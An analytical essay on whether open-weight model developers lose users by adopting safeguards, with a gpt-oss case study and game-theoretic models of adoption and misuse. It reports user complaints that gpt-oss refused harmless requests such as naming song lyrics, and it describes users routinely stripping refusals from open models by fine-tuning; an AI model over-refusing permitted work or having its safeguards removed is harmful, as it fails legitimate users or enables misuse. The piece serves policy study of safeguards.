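A tamper-resistant safeguard would prevent users from altering the model, or at least make it much harder. It is reasonable to infer from the two cases that people who had relied on that option would then have to accept the safeguard, stay with an older version or move to a rival. Removing refusals takes minutes, and users altered the models they already liked. Restoring filtered images took new data and training, and the group that pursued this most seriously thought it needed a fundraising campaign. Many users preferred an older version, even though Stability AI had invited them to fine-tune the new one.

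Still, the two cases differ in more than how hard the safeguard is to undo. Version 2.0 had a new encoder and produced worse pictures of people, so users had reasons to avoid it even if they could easily have restored the explicit content. Far more people are interested in pornography than in biological weapons. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also drew complaints, is a closer comparison for language models.

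The subject a safeguard covers probably matters more to users than how hard the safeguard is to remove. Suppose Alibaba filtered hazardous biology out of Qwen's training data and kept its ordinary refusal training. Someone who wanted the model to write erotic fiction could still remove the refusals in minutes and would never notice the filter. Only people who wanted the missing biology would have to look for another model, and they appear to be a very small part of the demand for altered models. None of the main uses that 10a Labs found has much to do with biology.

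Cybersecurity would be harder. If applications are a rough guide to users, about 16 per cent of the people who use altered models want them for security work. Altered models make up around 3 per cent of downloads, so that is about 0.5 per cent of a developer's users. The larger danger would again be false positives, because a filter that also weakened ordinary programming would affect many more people, most of whom had never considered using an altered model.

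A safeguard that made refusals permanent would affect everyone who now uses copies with the refusals removed. Even if all of them left, the developer would lose perhaps 3 per cent of its downloads. Meta's decline after Llama 3.1 was much larger. A lock that prevented all fine-tuning would be much worse for the developer, because it would also drive away users who fine-tune for other reasons, such as the accounting firm.

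Three per cent could understate the loss if these users are unusually active. Enthusiasts write guides, test new models and repackage them for others. However, the people who repackage altered models vary in how much they focus on them. 10a Labs found that three accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Altered models made up about three-quarters or more of the output of two of these accounts, so their owners might well lose interest in a model family that nobody could alter. The third account had published over 26,000 models, only 6 per cent of them altered, and its owner would presumably continue as before.

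How much a developer would miss these users depends on who they are and on its business. A developer that sells cloud computing to businesses gains little from hobbyists who run everything at home, and might be glad to lose people who make fraud software. A developer that wants to be the default among enthusiasts has more to lose. Kamachee and colleagues' figures for video generators suggest that a model can attract interest without much of it coming from people who want explicit content. On Civitai and a related archive, the video model Mochi 1 accounted for 13.6 per cent of search hits for ordinary models but only 0.7 per cent of those for explicit ones.

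Users who did object might not switch to a rival at once. They could keep using altered copies of the developer's previous model, since other copies usually survive elsewhere when a hosting site removes one. Many Stable Diffusion users stayed with version 1.5 for years in this way. Language models go out of date faster, at least for people who care about capability. A user who kept an altered copy of last year's Qwen would fall further behind with every new release, and would eventually compare the latest safeguarded Qwen with rival models that lacked the safeguard.

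## Did its safeguards cost OpenAI's gpt-oss users?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* calls them its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Many early users complained about the safeguards, and some predicted that nobody would build much on the models. By May 2026, each had more downloads than any other language model in its size class. Gpt-oss is the best available test of the claim that a heavily safeguarded open model loses the competition for users, though a limited one, because OpenAI did not train it to resist fine-tuning.

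### The safeguards, and other reasons to look elsewhere

OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. In post-training, it taught the models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice and to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying. It also taught them to prioritize instructions from whoever runs the model over those from the person chatting with it, so that a business can set its own limits.

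On realistic conversations involving harassment or threats, the 120B gpt-oss model avoided unsafe answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. These tests only check whether an answer is unsafe, so a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. The scores therefore don't measure how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests.

Anyone can still fine-tune the models. OpenAI advertises this as a feature on the Hugging Face page for the larger version, *gpt-oss-120b*. Fine-tuning the 120B model takes one server with H100 chips, and the 20B model can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware. On release day, Lambert speculated in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* that OpenAI had made the refusals hard to fine-tune away, but the model card describes no such training.

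Fine-tuners had several other reasons to prefer a different model:

- **No base model.** OpenAI published only the finished versions, so anyone who adapts gpt-oss starts from a model that already has OpenAI's refusals and style of answering.
- **A low-precision format.** OpenAI stores most of the weights in MXFP4, which uses about 4.25 bits per weight where 16 is common. This lets the 120B model run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, but it is awkward for training. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values, so rounding would erase most of the tiny changes that fine-tuning makes. Someone who wants to retrain all the weights generally has to convert them to 16 bits first, and the 120B model would then take up about 234 gigabytes.
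- **A new conversation format.** The models need their input in a layout called harmony and do not work properly without it. The accounting firm would have to convert its old support tickets before training on them.
- **Narrow knowledge.** On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 120B model answered 16.8 per cent correctly and the 20B model 6.7 per cent. The score for o4-mini was 23.4 per cent.

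OpenAI attributes the models' weak factual knowledge to their size. Several early users suspected that the company had trained them mainly on text written by other models, to avoid copyright claims or unsafe content. Filtering out hazardous biology could hardly explain why the models know so little about films and songs. But if OpenAI chose its other training text partly for safety, then its safeguards also contributed to the missing knowledge. The company has published too little about its training data to settle this.

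The biology filter itself seems to have done little harm to performance. The 120B model almost matched o3, a stronger closed model, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic medical conversations. But nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, so the loss could be zero or a few points.

### A divided first week

The day after gpt-oss was released, the technology site VentureBeat judged that opinion of it was split almost evenly. The site cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which rated the 120B model the most capable American open-weight model but placed it behind DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3. On SpeechMap, which measures how often models comply with requests for disallowed or politically sensitive text, the 120B model complied less than 40 per cent of the time, near the bottom among open models.

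Many complaints were about everyday use. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, from the newsletter thezvi, collected several. One user typed lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song. Others found equations in the poems it wrote. VentureBeat quoted a commentator who predicted that "no good derivative models" would come from the release.

The models also drew strong praise. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, called them "very impressive". A programmer quoted by thezvi found the 120B model smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3 in a few of his own tests, and much faster and cheaper.

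Some of the disappointment came from problems with running the models rather than from OpenAI's choices about safety. One tester ran the same benchmark through different hosting companies, and changing host raised the 120B model's score from 35.5 to 40.2 per cent and the 20B model's from 30.0 to 35.9. Interconnects later wrote that implementation difficulties had plagued gpt-oss at first, and attributed them to the new number format and complicated tool use. A user on a badly configured host could easily have blamed the safeguards for a difference of about five points, which is more than O'Brien and colleagues measured for filtering on any of their average scores.

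### Downloads did not fade

The Relative Adoption Metric compares a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of its size at the same age. The 120B model scored 19.2 after seven days. Lambert and Brand report that its score fell to 10.2 after two weeks, rose to 21.7 after 90 days and was still 20.3 after 180. The model averaged about 51,000 downloads a day in its second week and about 120,000 a day over the next 16 days. This pattern is consistent with hosting companies fixing the early problems, but it could have other causes.

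By 23 May 2026, 291 days after its release, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads. The runner-up among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had 37.6 million. gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, six times as many as Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, the runner-up in its size class. Both gpt-oss models led even though the runners-up had been available for much longer.

Downloads also held up over time. The 120B model averaged about 119,000 downloads a day over its first 180 days and 147,000 a day from then until late May. The 20B model had 7.35 million downloads in the month to mid-April, according to OpenAI's organisation page on Hugging Face, and 7.39 million in the month to 26 May, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page.

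Automated tests probably account for many of these downloads, especially of the smaller model. Measured by hosted use, gpt-oss looks less popular, since neither model was among the top six on OpenRouter in mid-2026. But gpt-oss was almost a year old by then, and OpenRouter's customers switch models easily.

### Fewer signs of people building on it

Researchers have adopted gpt-oss much less than its downloads might suggest. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that merely mentioned one. In papers from the first half of 2026, the main open-weight families appeared as follows, in per cent:

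| Model family | Papers that used one family | Papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9 | 14.6 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Kimi | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Papers that use several model families are often comparisons, in which researchers include the models they think readers will expect. Qwen appeared in about ten times as many of these papers as gpt-oss, which roughly fits its lead of about thirteen to one in monthly downloads. Among papers that relied on a single family, Qwen's lead was 34 to one. Researchers seem willing to test gpt-oss but reluctant to make it their main model.

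The short time gpt-oss had been on the market explains some of this. A paper published in February 2026 may report experiments from the previous summer, before gpt-oss existed or when hosts were still struggling with it. But Mistral came out almost two years earlier and reached only 0.8 per cent. Dunivin also counts each family as a whole, so two gpt-oss models are compared with dozens of Qwen models.

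Geography explains some of the rest. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no observed link to China. But a large gap remains, because even if all 105 single-family gpt-oss papers came from outside China, the model's share there would be only about 1 per cent.

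The safeguards might account for part of that gap, but Lambert gave a simpler reason on release day. He expected researchers and hobbyists to keep using Qwen almost exclusively, because they work best with small base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that use all their weights for every word. OpenAI offered no such model, and removing the safeguards from gpt-oss would not have changed that.

The number of derivatives is harder to establish. A Hugging Face post from the launch period compares gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1, which had 550 derivatives in its first week, and puts gpt-oss ahead on "adoption and engagement". So people started making derivatives quickly, whatever their quality. Many were only conversions for home computers. Three of the five most downloaded versions of gpt-oss were conversions by outsiders, and these three accounted for about 1.5 million of the five versions' 3.9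 million downloads.

Lambert and Brand's regional figures, which leave out such conversions, give a rough ceiling for OpenAI's share of new derivatives in later months. In February 2026 Chinese developers' models accounted for 70 per cent and European developers' for 4 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for American ones. Meta had 11 per cent. If Google had its usual 10 per cent or so, about 5 per cent was left for OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and all other American developers combined.

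OpenAI's two models were downloaded nearly 12 million times a month in spring 2026, about 5 per cent of the February total for Qwen and eight other leading developers. OpenAI's share of derivatives was at best in line with this, and probably lower, because the 5 per cent of derivatives must include some based on other American developers' models. That is a weak result for the most downloaded model in two size classes, but far from the complete failure that early critics predicted.

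### Why the complaints mattered so little

Most people who download a model never ask it for anything that would trigger a refusal. SpeechMap selects requests that models tend to refuse, whereas the accounting firm's customers ask about invoices and passwords. The firm may prefer a model that declines abusive or illegal requests, since its name is on the chatbot. Users who did object could remove the refusals, as they do with Qwen and Llama. Within days of the release, thezvi reprinted one claimed method of bypassing them.

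The models were also cheap to run. The 120B version is fast because it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, and it needs only one GPU, while many rivals in its class need several. Qwen3-235B, for example, would take up about 125 gigabytes of memory even at the same low precision. Lambert estimated on release day that running gpt-oss would cost at most a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o4-mini.

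Later models of almost the same size had fewer downloads, so size alone cannot explain the lead. After 60 days, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads, compared with 5.2 million for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B and 3.2 million for Qwen3.5-122B. The other two came out in 2026, when the market was larger, so the comparison probably understates OpenAI's advantage. But Qwen3.5 came in more sizes, and some users may have picked a smaller or larger version instead.

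The licence does not set gpt-oss apart from Qwen either, because many Qwen models also use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's brand is a more likely explanation for gpt-oss's success. Lambert called OpenAI the best-known name in AI and thought the release was aimed at businesses that wanted to try an open model. Many Western organisations also wanted an alternative to Chinese models, which would help explain why Nvidia's model did well too.

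These advantages could have hidden a loss of downloads caused by the safeguards. If gpt-oss had refused less, its larger model might have had 45 million downloads instead of 38 million, and no available figure can rule that out. The case does refute the claim that visible safeguards always make an open model fail. Users complained loudly about gpt-oss, as they had about Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it still led its class nine months later.

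### What the case cannot test

Unlike Stability AI's users, who could reject version 2.0 and keep version 1.5, OpenAI's users had no recent open-weight version with weaker safeguards to go back to. OpenAI also had few existing open-weight users to lose. Its experience shows that a safeguarded model can attract users, but Alibaba would face a different risk if it added unpopular safeguards to the next Qwen, because its users could keep the version they already have.

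A stronger successor to gpt-oss would have tested this, but OpenAI does not seem to have released one. In early September 2026, its developer documentation page *gpt-oss-120b* still described that model as OpenAI's most powerful open-weight one. The company did release two versions called gpt-oss-safeguard, specialised moderation tools that reason about whether content breaks a written policy. In mid-April they had about 93,000 downloads a month between them, less than 1 per cent of the figure for the original pair. Because the tools are so specialised, their low download numbers are weak evidence of how general users feel about safeguards.

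The pretraining filter is the only one of OpenAI's safeguards that could in principle survive fine-tuning, and it drew hardly any complaints. Users objected to refusals about lyrics and gaps in general knowledge, not to missing biology. This is weak evidence that a developer can filter a narrow, dangerous subject without most customers noticing. The test that Casper and colleagues cite found the filter ineffective, so it may have removed too little for customers to notice.

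Above all, the case cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had made gpt-oss resist fine-tuning. People who only run the model might not have noticed a lock like SpecDef, which leaves a model's answers unchanged. Fine-tuners would have noticed at once, and gpt-oss was already weakest among them. The outsiders who converted the model for home computers might also have had trouble. A new number format alone caused problems in the first weeks, and a lock that added unfamiliar layers to the network could have caused more. OpenAI might then also have lost some of the many people who downloaded those conversions and never intended to fine-tune anything.

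## When does adopting a safeguard alone defeat its purpose?

A developer that adopts a safeguard alone can lose legitimate users to a rival. The safeguard can also fail to prevent misuse, because people can get the dangerous capability from a comparable model without it. Even if Alibaba could filter hazardous biology out of Qwen without losing any customers, someone who wanted help with a pathogen could download an unfiltered model from DeepSeek.

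Customers and misusers also compare models differently. The accounting firm wants good answers about invoices and weighs them against the work of switching. A misuser wants the model with the most knowledge about the pathogen and could probably switch with little work. DeepSeek's model might therefore be a good replacement for Qwen for the accounting firm but a poor one for the misuser, or the other way round. The number of customers who left would be very weak evidence of whether Alibaba's filter had protected anyone.

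### How many users would leave

Suppose two developers have equally good models and half the market each, and one of them adopts a safeguard. A simple formula for the adopter's new share is

s = 1 / (1 + e^x)

Here x is the safeguard tax multiplied by users' sensitivity to it. The adopter keeps 38 per cent of the market at x = 0.5, 27 per cent at x = 1 and 12 per cent at x = 2. The share falls gradually because users differ, and some have reasons to stay that outweigh a large loss of quality. These numbers, like those in the calculations below, are illustrative, not market measurements.

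The adopter's share depends as much on users' sensitivity to lost performance as on the tax itself. Suppose each point lost on a benchmark added 0.1 to x. The stricter biology filter reduced scores by about 1.7 points in O'Brien and colleagues' small models, and a loss of that size would leave the adopter with a 46 per cent share. A loss of 20 points, like TAR's, would leave it with 12 per cent. If users were three times as sensitive, the filter alone would reduce the share to about 38 per cent. Lambert and Brand suspect that small leads in quality produce large leads in adoption, which would mean that sensitivity is high.

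Real models are not interchangeable, which lowers sensitivity. A firm that needs good German, or a model that fits on its one graphics card, will tolerate a larger loss before it switches. An adopter may also start with an advantage, a, in quality, price or reputation, which makes its share 1 / (1 + e^(x − a)). If a and x are both 0.5, the adopter keeps half the market and seems to have lost no users, but it would have had 62 per cent without the safeguard. OpenAI's gpt-oss could be such a case.

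### When popularity attracts users

The formula so far leaves out the network effect that helps popular models. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe the same effect for personal computers, where buyers care how many other people own similar hardware because that determines how much software there will be. Adding this effect to the formula gives

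s = 1 / (1 + e^(x − g(2s − 1)))

The number g measures how strongly users prefer the more popular model. The share s now appears on both sides of the equation because a model's share affects how many users choose it. At x = 0.5 and g = 1, the tax first reduces the adopter's share from 50 to 38 per cent. This makes the model less popular, so more users leave and the share falls to 32 per cent, then 30, and settles at about 28. The network effect nearly doubles the loss, from 12 percentage points to 22.

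If g is above 2, the market can tip towards one developer even without a safeguard. Near an even split, a lead of one point attracts a further g/2 points, so when g is above 2, each gain produces a larger one. Brock and Durlauf (1995), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, analyse choices of this general kind and find that several stable outcomes become possible once social influence passes a threshold.

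The tax biases tipping against the adopter. At x = 0.5 and g = 2, the adopter ends up with about 11.5 per cent, and a small share remains the only possible outcome until g reaches roughly 3.1. Above that, the adopter can also become dominant. At g = 4, its share settles at either 1 or 96 per cent, and it gets the larger share only if it starts with more than about 63 per cent. A dominant developer would have 98 per cent without the tax, so the safeguard lowers its share by only two points. Starkweather (2003), in *Modeling Network Externalities, Network Effects, and Product Compatibility with Logit Demand*, similarly finds in a related model that a dominant producer can stay dominant even with an inferior product.

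An established leader such as Alibaba might therefore survive adopting a safeguard that would ruin a newcomer. But Mistral and Meta were also leaders, and both quickly lost that position. Either g is well below 4 in this market or the gaps in quality were large enough to overcome it, and both explanations would give Alibaba reason to worry.

Expectations matter in such markets because users choose partly by guessing what others will choose. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a seller can become dominant solely because consumers expect it to. Similarly, the early prediction that nobody would make good derivatives of gpt-oss could have come true by discouraging people from trying.

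Laboratory markets seem to tip easily toward a single platform. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes experiments in which researchers designed half of the markets to tip and half to sustain two platforms. Nearly all of them tipped, even when the platforms were identical. However, those markets lacked the differences in language, size and hardware that keep some users of open-weight models from switching to another.

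Compatibility makes a market less likely to tip. Katz and Shapiro find that when all products work together, the only equilibrium is an even split of the market between firms, because every buyer benefits from the whole network whichever brand they choose. Open-weight models are partly compatible. An adapter fits only one model, but the accounting firm can run and fine-tune Qwen or Llama with the same software. If a lock like SpecDef stopped a model from working with those shared tools, the adopter would bear the tax and also lose part of the common network.

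### When fine-tuning costs more

Many users also improve the model they pick, which the calculation so far leaves out. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it to one field. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how far to develop the model's performance, and the specialist chooses how much to add. In the paper's example, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue equals performance and the generalist's share is 80 per cent, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs.

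Laufer and colleagues find that specialists fall into three groups: contributors, who invest in improving the model; free-riders, who sell it as it is; and abstainers, who don't use it. A safeguard that makes fine-tuning harder could turn contributors into free-riders or abstainers. The accounting firm might give up fine-tuning on its support tickets and use the model unchanged. Specialists also have some power over the generalist because they can threaten to leave, which would make the technology less widely used.

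With a free model, there is usually no revenue to divide. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, adapt the game to open models by giving the generalist a reputational benefit instead. This benefit is proportional to the performance that the specialist finally reaches, so the developer gains when others improve its model. For a fully open model, the specialist chooses the final performance α₁ to maximise

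α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² − c · α₁

Here α₀ is the model's performance at release, and c is the cost of running it per unit of performance. With c = 0.1, a value Qiu and colleagues use, the best choice is to raise performance by 0.45. If a safeguard doubled the cost of fine-tuning, the squared term would double and the best improvement would halve to 0.225. The developer's reputation would suffer even if every specialist stayed.

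These games have one generalist, so a dissatisfied specialist has no rival model to choose. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds investment in safety to the same kind of game but still has only one generalist. In the open-weight market, a specialist who abstains from one model can adopt another the same day, so the threat to leave is probably stronger than in these games.

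### Would the rival adopt it too?

A developer that adopts a safeguard alone may also gain something. Let B be the benefit a developer gets from its own safeguard whatever its rival does, for example from customers who prefer a safeguarded model. Let S be a further benefit that each developer gets only if both adopt, for example from avoiding an attack that would lead governments to restrict all open-weight models. B and S are in the same units as the whole market, which is worth 100.

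At x = 0.5, without a network effect, a lone adopter has 38 and its rival has 62. If both adopt, their models are equally taxed and they return to 50 each. One developer's payoffs are then as follows:

| | Neither adopts | It adopts alone | Both adopt | Only the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 15, S = 0 | 50 | 53 | 65 | 62 |
| B = 5, S = 10 | 50 | 43 | 65 | 62 |
| B = 5, S = 5 | 50 | 43 | 60 | 62 |

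With B = 15, each developer does better by adopting, whatever the other does. With B = 5 and S = 10, each does better by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With B = S = 5, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by holding out, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both adopted.

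Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same kind of table for two AI companies choosing whether to develop responsibly. They add p, the probability that a company assigns to the other cooperating. In the example here, adopting costs 12 points of market share whatever the rival does, so a developer should adopt if

B + p · S > 12

In the stag hunt, this means p must be above 70 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a p of 100 per cent is not enough, because B and S add up to only 10. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes solve only the stag hunt. Reassurance about a rival's plans, for example, could persuade a developer in the stag hunt, but in the dilemma it would only confirm that holding out yields 62.

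A developer in the stag hunt can also adopt the safeguard first. Once its rival sees this, the rival would earn 65 by adopting it too and 62 by holding out, so it should follow. If the rival takes six months to do so, the first developer earns 43 instead of 50 in each of those months and 65 afterwards. It would recover the loss in about three more months if the customers who left came back.

Network effects make cooperation harder. At g = 1, a developer that adopts alone loses 22 points, so a private benefit of 15 no longer covers the loss. The case with B = 5 and S = 10, where both developers would have adopted the safeguard with a little trust, becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither will. Holding out against an adopter now yields 72, while joint adoption still yields 65.

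Developers release new models every few months, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated games are generally easier to solve, since a company that stops cooperating can expect retaliation. With B = S = 5 and no network effect, a developer that drops its safeguard gains 2 points in the first round. If its rival then drops its own for good, the developer loses 10 points in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if each round matters to the developer at least a sixth as much as the one before. With the network effect, this threshold rises to just over half.

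Retaliation works only if developers can tell what their rivals have done. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. Pretraining filters, for example, are hard to check because outsiders rarely see the data. Retaliation would also harm everyone else, because a developer that answered a rival by publishing an unsafeguarded model could not take that model back, even if it cooperated again in the next round.

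Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which is a deliberately pessimistic simplification, and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Both assumptions may be too pessimistic here. Some employees and investors care about misuse for its own sake, which would raise B. Qwen also overtook Llama despite starting later, so a few weeks' delay to add a safeguard may not be decisive.

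### More developers and unequal taxes

With n equally good models, the share formula for a lone adopter becomes 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^x). At x = 0.5, an adopter with one rival loses about a quarter of its users. With five rivals, it loses 35 per cent of them, as its share falls from 16.7 to 10.8 per cent. More rivals increase the loss only slightly, to a limit of about 39 per cent.

The last holdout among six developers gains more than the first adopter loses. When the other five all have the safeguard, the holdout's share is 24.8 per cent, almost 50 per cent more than an even share. This gives the remaining developers a reason not to follow once most have adopted, at least if users dislike the safeguard. The last holdout has the most to gain from refusing, and its refusal spoils the protection for everybody.

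A developer also has to trust more rivals. If it thinks each of its five rivals has a 90 per cent chance of adopting, and that they decide independently, the chance that all five will adopt is only 59 per cent, which would not have been enough in the two-developer stag hunt.

Some developers may lose much more market share than others by adopting the same safeguard. Suppose one of two developers sells mainly to firms like the accounting firm, for which x = 0.1, and the other sells to security companies, for which x = 1. Both have B = 5 and S = 10. The first loses only 2.5 points by adopting alone and gains 5, so it adopts. The second now has 52.5 per cent of the market. Adopting would reduce its share to about 29 per cent, a loss of nearly 24 points for a benefit of 15, so it does not adopt. The first developer gains overall from the safeguard, but misusers can still use the second developer's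 model.

Developers may not know each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study groups in which each member knows only their own cost of contributing and the result depends on the smallest contribution. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A developer of open-weight models is in a similar position if it cannot tell whether a rival refuses to adopt the filter because it would ruin the rival's product or because refusing is convenient.

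### The least protected comparable model

A misuser who can choose freely among equally capable models will take the one with the weakest safeguard. Protection against misuse is therefore what economists call a weakest-link good, a benefit that depends on the smallest contribution. Jack Hirshleifer analysed such goods in 1983. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies Hirshleifer's analysis to computer security and compares a weakest-link system to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

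In Varian's version, each party chooses an effort and receives

P(lowest effort) · v − c · (own effort)

When the probability that a system holds depends on the lowest effort any party makes, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party. The party with the lowest benefit from the system holding, relative to its cost per unit of effort, therefore sets the level for everyone. By this reasoning, a safeguard that only one party adopts adds no protection, however well it works.

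But free riding should be rarer with weakest-link goods than with goods that depend on total effort. If everyone else has built their part of the wall, the last builder knows that the city's safety depends on closing the remaining gap and cannot leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirm this. Varian adds that when parties act in turn and can see what others have done, they should reach the best of the possible equilibria. Going first works in the stag hunt for the same reason.

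Open-weight developers differ from the wall builders because they can win customers from one another by skipping a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two developers 5 in computing and brings each of them 10 if both adopt it. If it had no effect on market shares, each would adopt it as long as the other did. But if holding out alone also wins market share worth 12, each holds out, because 12 is more than the net gain of 5 from adopting together. The encouraging results for weakest-link goods should therefore apply best to safeguards that users hardly notice, and pretraining filters may be among them.

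The number of developers matters in this model only when their costs differ. Varian finds that when the parties are identical, the best equilibrium is also best for the group, however many parties there are. When costs are unequal, each new party may be less willing to adopt the safeguard than any before it, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. Open-weight developers include cloud companies, chip makers and start-ups in several countries, so their costs and benefits are probably very unequal.

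Even joint adoption would leave older models available. If last year's unsafeguarded Llama or Qwen already gives useful help with an attack, filtering that knowledge out of every new model adds little protection. The shared benefit S therefore comes mainly from abilities that no unsafeguarded open-weight model has yet, and it shrinks each time a developer releases a capable model without the safeguard before the others agree to adopt it.

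### What a lead of a few months buys

A weak safeguard on a rival's model matters only if that model has the dangerous capability. As long as a developer's safeguarded model is more capable than every unsafeguarded one, the developer can protect the extra capabilities on its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a lead lets a team be more cautious. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is their "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

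Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

This is therefore the highest safety level, up to a maximum of 1, that the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, that level is only 0.2. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), it would be 0.4.

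More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With e = 1, the probability of disaster is therefore 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The open-weight market resembles this version of the model because anyone can test a published AI model, and it has many close competitors.

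The race has one winner, and only the winner's safety matters, whereas open-weight developers keep releasing models and misusers can choose the least safe one. In both cases, though, a lead can offset the competitive disadvantage of adopting a safeguard. In the share formula, an adopter with an advantage of a keeps at least half of a two-developer market as long as x is no larger than a.

When a safeguard lowers a model's performance, it reduces the lead that customers see. On the rough conversion from benchmark points to months of progress, the stricter biology filter set performance back about six weeks and TAR about 17 months. A developer six months ahead would still be more than four months ahead with the filter but 11 months behind with TAR. The delay for misusers does not depend on the performance loss in the same way. If rivals need six months to match the dangerous capability, misusers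 have to wait six months with either safeguard, as long as the safeguard holds.

Protection ends when a comparable unsafeguarded model appears or when someone removes the safeguard, whichever happens first. If rivals catch up in four months, a safeguard that takes a year to remove protects no better than one that takes four months. A lone adopter should therefore prefer a less burdensome safeguard that lasts about as long as its lead. A stronger, more burdensome one would make sense only if other developers are likely to adopt it too. The time until the first removal matters more than the average time, because whoever removes the safeguard first can publish the modified model, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed.

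Even a temporary lead can be worth having. If the most capable developer safeguards every release and stays six months ahead, misusers remain six months behind the best open-weight model. Closed models add to the delay. Qiu and colleagues observe that closed models are several months ahead of open-weight models, so companies initially control many new capabilities. A safeguard on the leading open-weight model extends that period.

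The value of the extra time depends on how others use it. A software company can fix many security flaws in six months if someone finds them. Preparing for a new pathogen may take years, so the same delay could achieve much less in biology. If a misuser is willing to wait, the delay only postpones an attack, unless the misuser loses interest or the police find them first.

A developer may not know how large its lead is. A rival could release an equally capable model a week later, and a model that leads on coding benchmarks may not lead in virology. The developer needs to compare how much each model helps with the dangerous task, which ordinary rankings do not measure.

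### Misusers who do not switch

The weakest-link argument assumes that misusers know which model suits them and can get it without effort. Some will not. Others will switch but end up with a less helpful model. Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack. Each has a 1 per cent chance of success without useful help from AI and a 5 per cent chance with the leading model. If that model's developer adopts an effective safeguard, the expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people switch and what they switch to:

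| Response to the safeguard | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| No safeguard, everyone uses the leading model | 5.0 |
| 98 switch to an equally helpful model | 4.9 |
| 80 switch to an equally helpful model | 4.2 |
| All switch to a model that gives a 3 per cent chance | 3.0 |
| 80 switch to a model that gives a 3 per cent chance | 2.6 |

In this example, a weaker substitute reduces harm more than some misusers' reluctance to switch does. The table probably overstates the effect of that reluctance because it gives every misuser the same chance of success. People who can't find another model are also unlikely to carry out a complicated attack, while a capable group would routinely compare several models.

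Switching models takes little effort for anyone who can run an open-weight model, even if they have to repeat some fine-tuning. The effort of switching is therefore most likely to stop casual misusers, who have no plan and use whatever model comes with a popular program.

Misusers may take longer to realise they need another model if a developer uses a filter rather than refusals. A user who is refused knows at once to look elsewhere, but a filtered model may give a fluent, wrong answer about a pathogen, and a user without expert knowledge might not notice the error. However, a developer that wants customers or officials to credit it for the filter has to publicise it, and misusers can then learn which model to avoid. The publicity that raises B could therefore reduce the protection.

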